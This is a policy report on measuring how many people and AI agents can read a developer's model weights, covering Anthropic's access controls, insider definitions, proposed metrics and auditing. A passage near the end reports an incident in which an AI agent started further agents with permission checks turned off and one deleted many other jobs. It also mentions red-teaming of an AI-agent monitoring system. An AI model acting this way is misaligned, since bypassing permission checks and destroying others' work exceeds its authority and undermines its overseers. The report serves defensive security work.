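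According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

The two-party rule replaced standing access to the weights with eligibility to request it. This does not by itself reduce the number of people who can read them, and Anthropic's description of the control does not include how many employees may request or approve access. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. It did not specify which controls, but any exception to the two-party rule would leave someone with standing access.

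Anthropic also began limiting how much data can flow out of the computing environments that hold its weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very hard for a thief to remove the weights before the company noticed. The limits apply at every layer, including for administrators who could bypass the approval step, so they would help even if the company's list of people who can read the weights were incomplete.

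Code review is the main protection against administrators who might change the software that handles weights. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the most sensitive code. It also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. If a developer let an AI system approve changes to code that loads weights in place of a person, the system would become part of the administrator layer.

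### Insiders who fall outside the standard

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers. The standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones. Despite their names, the two groups differ in access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights and cannot request any. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request it for a limited time.

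Anthropic records that before 14 May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment, made shortly before the company activated the standard, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them.

A highly skilled engineer with no access therefore counts as a basic insider, while a junior researcher who may request access counts as a sophisticated one. Sophisticated insiders are the employees best placed to copy the weights, though they still face the two-party rule. Anthropic could argue that a standard aimed mainly at outside criminals need not stop the few people it trusts most. This exclusion matters more if it covers 1,000 people than if it covers 50, which is another reason to want the number.

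DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers saw an alleged recording attempt as evidence that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case is more relevant to protecting research ideas than weights, because a secret recording can capture a conversation but not a terabyte of numbers.

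### The dispute over partner staff

A public argument about Anthropic's policy depended on whether employees of its cloud providers count as insiders. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the ASL-3 standard, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams, must cover such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers run Anthropic's models. If executives at those companies could order staff to open the machines, Anthropic would be relying on their restraint.

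An Anthropic employee first replied that this threat was out of scope because the May 2025 amendment had excluded sophisticated insiders. The critic answered that "insiders" normally means a company's employees and contractors, and estimated that the company's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had assumed 50 to 100.

The employee disputed that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights, and defined sophisticated insiders more narrowly, as people with authorized access to the weights themselves. Under this definition, Anthropic has to be protected against a data center worker who can touch the machines but has no such authorization. The employee believed that it was, but reported not knowing all the details of how the company had vetted its partners and said the judgment belonged to others there.

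This answer settled much of the disagreement about what the policy meant, though it did not match the policy's wording, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights". It did not settle the factual question of whether staff at a cloud company could extract weights from machines they control. One participant argued that they could not, because Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and an outside security firm had reviewed the design. The critic replied that a skilled team with unlimited physical access to the hardware could probably defeat such protections.

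RAND's findings partly support the critic on hardware, since confidential computing on graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks in 2024. But a thief would also need time alone with the right machine in a guarded building, which few data center workers have. Anthropic requires its partners to match its own security controls, including protections against insiders and approval for access to model deployments. When counting who can read the weights, it makes sense to put partner staff in a separate layer and note what they can reach, rather than argue over whether they are insiders.

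### Current policy and legal duties

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models with more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but says it cannot commit to this on its own.

The policy also recommends stricter treatment of insiders once AI systems can replace a developer's research staff or dramatically speed up progress in AI. Even employees with the most access should then not gain a significantly greater ability to cause a catastrophe, and controls or monitoring should stop everyone, up to the chief executive, from evading the company's rules on how its models may be used. The 2025 standard left these people out of scope.

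Anthropic counts AI systems as possible insiders too. It plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behavior by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This monitoring could detect an agent that reads weights without a good reason, but the developer would still need an inventory of which agents can read them.

Governments have begun to regulate how developers protect weights, but not how many people can read them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for signatories to limit how many people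 can reach unreleased weights without going through a copy-resistant interface. Neither sets a maximum, so a developer might satisfy both with 20 such people or with 200.

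## Metrics that show whether the set of weight readers is shrinking

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a security drive begun in April had cut the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives no counts and does not mention people who can request access. The reduction was probably real, but a developer could truthfully make the same announcement after a change that let more people copy its weights.

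### A cut of 83 percent that adds 30 people

A hypothetical developer starts with 120 people who have standing access to its weights and 30 administrators who can change the access rules. It then removes standing access from 100 people and sets up a request system, with 130 people eligible to request access and 15 more administrators.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standing readers | 120 | 20 |
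| Eligible readers | 0 | 130 |
| Administrators | 30 | 45 |
| People in two groups, subtracted once | −10 | −25 |
| Distinct people who can get a copy | 140 | 170 |

The developer can announce that direct access fell by 83 percent, from 120 people to 20, even though the number of people able to get a copy rose by 21 percent.

The change still helped. Before it, all 140 people could take a copy without anyone's agreement, and now most of the eligible readers need a colleague's approval. If all 25 people in two groups are eligible readers who are also administrators, and nobody reviews what administrators do, 65 people (20 + 45) can still take a copy alone. Having a second person review every change to the rules would reduce that to 20.

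### Seven measures

Published work supplies only some of the measures a developer needs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level of access. One of its levels is access to weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. In 2025 Anthropic planned to make its metrics on resolving exceptions to its security controls more visible. RAND expects developers that do not block unauthorized copies to search for them. The remaining measures are this report's own proposals and still need testing at a real developer.

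| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct people | People in at least one group of readers | Access policies, map of control paths, partners' staff lists | Adapted from published counts by level |
| People who can act alone | Distinct people left after deleting every path that needs someone else's approval | The same map, with approvals marked | Proposed here |
| Person-hours of access | Sum of the hours in which each person's account can open the weights | Start and end time of every grant | Proposed here |
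| Additions and removals | People on this month's list but not last month's, and the reverse | Two saved lists of names | Proposed here |
| Copies and search coverage | Copies found, and storage searched ÷ storage that could hold a copy | Inventory of storage, search results | Searches from published work, coverage proposed here |
| Open exceptions | Number open, and days since each one began | Register of exceptions | Published plan |
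| Readers who used their access | People who opened the weights ÷ people who could have | Access logs for a fixed window | Standard for cloud permissions, applied here to weights |

### Counting each person once

The number of distinct people is the size of the combined set:

distinct people = |S ∪ E ∪ A ∪ P|

S is the set of standing readers, E the eligible readers, A the administrators and P the partner staff. The developer can read S and E from its policies and the settings of its request system. To find A, it searches backward along control paths from the storage, the encryption keys and the code that loads the weights. Partners have to supply P. The developer then merges the lists by person instead of by account, because many administrators have one account for office work and another for privileged work.

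The counts by level that Delaney and colleagues propose are easier to collect, but adding them together counts some people more than once. In the example, they sum to 195 when there are only 170 people. A count of people with permission to open the weights would also leave out administrators who lack that permission but could grant it to themselves.

People and software that can read the weights need separate counts. A developer may have thousands of servers that load the weights, so a combined total would hardly change if 50 people lost access.

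The easiest way to lower the count of distinct people who can read the weights is to leave a group out. A developer might hand its server administration to a contractor and stop counting the staff who do it. It might also report only on its newest model. If 90 people can read that model, but 400 can use a research cluster that holds last year's nearly as capable model, the figure of 90 is misleading. Reporting a separate count for each model that would still be dangerous if stolen avoids this.

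Dividing by the number of employees, as the exposure percentage for tier 0 does, creates another loophole. If 170 of 3,000 employees are readers and the company hires 1,000 people without access, the share falls from 5.7 to 4.3 percent even though no reader has lost access.

### Who can act alone

To find the people who can act alone, the developer takes its map of control paths, deletes every link that works only with another person's approval, and searches backward again. Anyone who still has a path can copy the weights without help. The number of these people is the best single indicator of what one dishonest employee, or an outsider with one employee's stolen login, could do.

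This metric is meaningful only if a second person actually reviews each request. An employee with two accounts might approve their own request, and a developer can improve the figure on paper by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

Approval rules affect how many pairs of people could conspire to copy the weights. If any of the 130 eligible readers may approve any other's request, there are 130 × 129 ÷ 2, or 8,385, such pairs. If only ten of the 130 may approve, each pair must include at least one of those ten, which leaves 1,245. The restriction removes 85 percent of the pairs without changing the number of readers. It also makes the ten approvers more attractive to bribe and gives each of them more requests to review.

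### Hours of access

Person-hours measure the total time that people's accounts can open the weights without further approval. A hypothetical developer has 40 standing readers, which comes to 40 × 730, or 29,200 person-hours in an average month. The developer replaces them with 60 eligible readers, who together make 200 requests a month for four hours of access each. Person-hours fall by 97 percent to 800, but the number of people who can get a copy rises by half.

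| Attacker | With 40 standing readers | With 60 eligible readers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who steals one reader's account and uses it at once | The account always opens the weights | The account opens them 1.8 percent of the time |
| Disloyal insider | 40 people, none of whom needs approval | 60 people, each of whom needs approval |
| Patient intruder who watches one reader's account | No wait | An average wait of nine days |

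Reducing the hours of access helps most against stolen accounts. Each eligible reader has access for about 13 of the month's 730 hours, so a thief who uses a stolen account at a random time will usually be unable to read the weights. The thief could still request access in the victim's name, but a colleague would see the request.

The hours of access make almost no difference to the risk from disloyal insiders, who can choose when to ask for it. If every reader is equally likely to turn dishonest, 60 people will make 50% more attempts than 40. The developer is better off only if the approval step stops or deters more than a third of those attempts. That is uncertain, because an insider whose job involves the weights can usually give a good reason for wanting them.

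An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop can wait for the employee to make a genuine request and then use the open session. The average eligible reader makes 3.3 requests a month. If requests come at random, the intruder has a 28 percent chance of seeing one within three days and a 96 percent chance within a month. Shorter access therefore helps a developer that finds intruders within days but does little for one that takes months. The number of distinct people also matters, because the intruder now has 60 laptops to try instead of 40.

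Four hours is also long enough to steal a model. At one gigabit per second, a 1-terabyte file takes about two hours and 13 minutes to copy. An attacker could copy 450 gigabytes in one hour, and RAND advises developers to assume that even a tenth of the file may be enough. Unless the developer also limits how fast data can leave, a fall from 29,200 hours to 800 gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but a single one could still be enough to steal the model.

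A developer can game this measure by reporting only standing hours, which in the example fall to zero, or by granting "temporary" access for 30 days and renewing it automatically. It can also count the hours people requested, even when their sessions stay open longer. The session start and end times in the storage system's log are better evidence than the request form.

### Additions and removals

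Each month, the developer saves the list of distinct people who can read the weights and compares it with the previous list to count additions and removals. The inflow and outflow model for privileged accounts uses these two rates to project where the number of readers is heading. With 170 readers, 12 additions and nine removals a month, the model projects that the number will tend toward about 227.

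The lists also provide a check, because

last month's count + additions − removals = this month's count

Suppose a developer starts with 170 weight readers, and its records of approved grants show 12 additions and nine removals. It should now have 173 readers, but a fresh search of the control paths finds 181. The eight extra people gained access without anyone recording it as a grant, perhaps because an administrator put one group inside another. Finding them is the most useful result, since they got access by a route that the approval process does not cover.

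The monthly count also leaves out people who have lost access, any of whom may have kept a copy. If 12 new people gain access and 12 others lose it every month for two years, the count stays at 170, but 458 people (170 + 288) have had the chance to copy the model. For this reason, a developer should watch additions more closely than removals. A developer can also lower the count by removing people just before it is taken and restoring them afterward, so the date should vary and nobody on the list should know it in advance.

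### Copies that nobody listed

An untracked copy of the weights makes every count of readers unreliable, so the developer has to search its storage for copies. It should report how many copies it found, how many were in unapproved locations, and how much of its storage it searched.

The share of storage searched overstates how good the search is, because a search can pass over a copy without recognizing it. The developer can measure this by planting decoys, which are files of random numbers in the same formats as real weights, including compressed and partial versions. If it searches 60 percent of its storage and the search finds 14 of the 20 decoys planted there, then

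chance of finding a stray copy = 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 percent

Three unapproved copies found at that rate would suggest about seven in total, so four have probably not been found. Even if the search found none, several could still exist, because a search of this quality would miss all of three stray copies about one time in five. Both estimates assume that unsearched storage resembles searched storage, which is optimistic, since storage that is hard to search tends to have the weakest controls.

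A developer can raise its coverage by leaving systems out of the denominator, such as employees' laptops or a partner's data center. A complete denominator will probably grow. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that Anthropic expects new computing capacity to come from providers whose security varies in maturity. Anthropic also uses technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Such controls reduce new stray copies but do not find existing ones.

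### Exceptions and their age

An exception lets someone bypass a control. For example, a training job may still use a permanent credential because its engineers have not adapted it to the request system.

The average age of exceptions is a poor summary because it falls when new ones are opened. If a developer has ten exceptions, each 200 days old, and opens 30 more, the average age drops to 50 days even though the number of exceptions has quadrupled. The number of open exceptions, the age of the oldest, and the number of people who have access through them are harder to misread. Closing an exception and opening an identical one resets its age, so the developer should date it from the first time anyone bypassed the control. A developer could also remove exceptions from the count by rewriting the rule to permit them.

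Some bypasses are never entered in the register. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited made the agent start further agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed the agents because of the deletion. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. The count of software readers therefore has to be based on what each agent can do, because logs of what agents did may be missing.

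### Readers who used their access

The share of eligible readers who opened the weights in the past 90 days suggests how much access the developer could remove. If 25 of the 60 eligible readers made all 200 requests, 42 percent used their access. Removing the other 35 would leave 25 readers, fewer than the 40 the developer had before it introduced requests. A 90-day window can miss people who rarely need access, but a mistaken removal does less harm here because a person who loses eligibility can ask to have it back.

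The measure does not work for administrators, because a person who manages encryption keys may be needed even if they never open the weights. Staff who fear losing access can also defeat it by opening the weights once a quarter without needing to, which adds to the risk. A check that is harder to game is to search the same logs for anyone who opened the weights but is not on the list of readers, which would show that the list is incomplete.

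### Recounts and restated figures

The team that controls access usually produces the count, so a second team should repeat it from different evidence. If the first team starts from the staff directory and checks who can read the weights, the second can start from the storage and the keys and trace who has access to them.

Comparing the two lists gives an estimate of how many people both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the first team finds 170 people, the second finds 160, and 150 names are on both lists, then

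estimated total = 170 × 160 ÷ 150 ≈ 181

The teams found 180 different people between them, so they probably missed one. This estimate is valid only if the teams miss people independently. If both teams use the same map of control paths, they will overlook any path missing from it, and their close agreement will be misleading.

A count of readers, like an exposure percentage, has to be recalculated for earlier dates when its definition changes. A developer might report 140 readers in January, then start counting 30 partner staff in June and report 160. If the same 30 had access in January, the comparable January figure is 170, so the number of readers fell by ten. A developer can work this out only if it kept its January data, and the NSA had lost its equivalent data.

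A sudden improvement in any metric that depends on logs is a reason to check the logging first. If a weight store stopped logging reads, the recorded number of people using their access would fall to zero. Anthropic had a similar fault in another system. Its August 2026 safety report revised a risk rating from February after the company found that traffic from its human-feedback vendors had run for nearly a year without classifiers that block biological-weapons content. The setting that disabled the classifiers had also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

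### What test attempts can and cannot prove

A developer can also put a dummy file in the weight store, under the same access rules as the real weights, and authorize testers to try to obtain it. If they succeed, they have found a path that is missing from the map, without touching a real model.

Failures prove less. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, and testers work from the accounts of 300 people chosen at random from those who are not on the list of readers. All 300 attempts fail. If a fraction *p* of such accounts could succeed, the chance of this result is

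(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The test therefore leaves open, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, that up to about 1 percent of staff could get the weights. In a firm of 3,000, that is 30 people. (A calculation that allows for the sample being a tenth of the firm gives 28.)

Some of the experts RAND interviewed would allow only "low tens" of readers in total, so thirty unlisted readers alone would exceed their limit. A developer that lists 20 readers and has ten more it doesn't know about would pass the test about one time in three. To detect a group of ten with 95 percent confidence, the testers would need to sample about 780 accounts, and to detect a single unlisted reader they would need to sample 2,850. Random sampling can expose a badly wrong count, but confirming a small one requires the full map of control paths and tests aimed at the accounts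 that the map shows to be one step away from access.

Automated testing might remove the need to sample. Anthropic already uses its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes (isolated environments) where it runs training and evaluation. A developer could have an AI agent try to reach the dummy file from each of its 3,000 accounts. An agent able to act as every employee would be among the most dangerous identities in the company, so the developer should run it on a replica of the system. The test could then find errors in the access rules, but it would miss problems caused by differences between the replica and the real system.

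The result also depends on who does the testing. If an accountant fails to find a way in after ten minutes, that is almost no evidence that a skilled intruder using the accountant's login would fail. Outside testers may try things that staff would not think of. The site rud.is reports that an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

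The developer also needs to test approvers, for example by sending them 50 requests with weak or false reasons, mixed in with genuine ones. If they approve 45 of those 50, eligible readers can almost act alone, even though the official rule requires approval.

### Publishing the counts or giving them to an auditor

A developer can reasonably keep the names of its weight readers secret, and it has even more reason to protect the map of control paths, because the map shows how to steal the weights. The number of readers is much less sensitive because it doesn't identify anyone. A high number might encourage a foreign intelligence service to try recruiting a reader, but such a service would probably try anyway.

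Developers have so far described their controls on model weights but not published how many people can read the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed ten notable controls without giving the number of people with access. Its August report also lists ten, but it withholds caveats on six and does not identify which six, according to rud.is. Anthropic does publish some security figures, such as the 5.2 percent of employees who worked on security in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

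Redaction can also hide information from outsiders while leaving it visible to insiders. Anthropic (2026) shares the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its security goals, with its board and all full-time employees. That is sensible for goals that many departments have to work on together, but insiders could exploit details about the defenses against them. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that developers send this information to regulators in a separate confidential annex. They recommend reports every three months, with updated access counts even in a routine quarter. If a company leaves out a category of evidence, it should explain why.

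Their guide is the closest thing to an existing proposal for tracking weight readers. A regulator could adopt it if the access levels separated standing readers, eligible readers and administrators, and if the report included a total that counts each person once. Without these changes, the developer with 170 readers could report only 20 in the row for weights.

A regulator would also have to check the numbers. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that without robust independent verification, even well-intentioned organizations may fall short of their obligations. One of their examples is the payment card industry, where companies must scan their systems for weaknesses. Some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities,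 so companies with serious unresolved problems received certificates. A developer's search for stray copies could also miss some, which is a reason for an outsider to plant the decoys.

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to govern the security of AI developers.

| Approach | How outsiders would check | What could happen to reader counts |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, government penetration tests | Regulators receive the counts and test them |
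| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Periodic audit by an outside assessor, vulnerability scans | Assessors see the counts of companies that apply |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside audit, public list of certified companies | Assessors see the counts and the public sees a pass |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal regime | Each company decides |

The last column is an inference, since the study is about security in general. Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to provide the most security and to burden companies the most. Government enforcement is particularly useful for reader counts because a government penetration test can produce evidence that the developer does not control, whereas the developer otherwise holds all of it. The extra burden would be modest for a developer that already counted its readers for its own use.

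A common criticism of rigid rules is that organizations treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. A legal maximum of 20 weight readers would be easy to understand and enforce, but companies would have a strong reason to move people into categories the law did not mention. A looser duty to keep the number as low as the work allows would be harder to evade by relabeling, but much harder to enforce, since an inspector would have to judge how many readers a research program needs. A workable compromise might be to require companies to report all the measures but cap only the number of people who can act alone.

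Private auditors are another option. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to confidential information. They want auditors to be able to set their own metrics. An auditor who could only verify the developer's chosen figure would have to confirm the 83 percent cut in the first example, because it is true. They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions fail. A count of readers would naturally expire when the developer opens a new data center or changes cloud provider.

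Auditors need enough access to do this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that below a minimum level of access, auditors can offer only limited assurance, and that the most technical material carries the highest security risk. An auditor can check reader counts without access to the weights, but needs the policies, the logs and the map. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They still expect auditors to rely partly on the company's own information for now, because audits that can rule out serious deception are not yet feasible.

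METR has already reported publicly on confidential evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR published its conclusions and stated that the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it. An auditor of weight readers could publish whether each measure is rising or falling, with the same kind of assurance.

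Developers also have some say over who examines them, which weakens any such assurance. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such access.

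It is probably best to give the counts and the map to an auditor or regulator and publish only an audited index for each measure, starting at 100. For the first invented developer, the index falls to 17 for standing readers and to 46 for people who can act alone, but rises to 121 for distinct people. An attacker learns almost nothing from these figures. If the developer has to publish all three, the public learns that the developer made theft by a single person harder but gave more people a way in.
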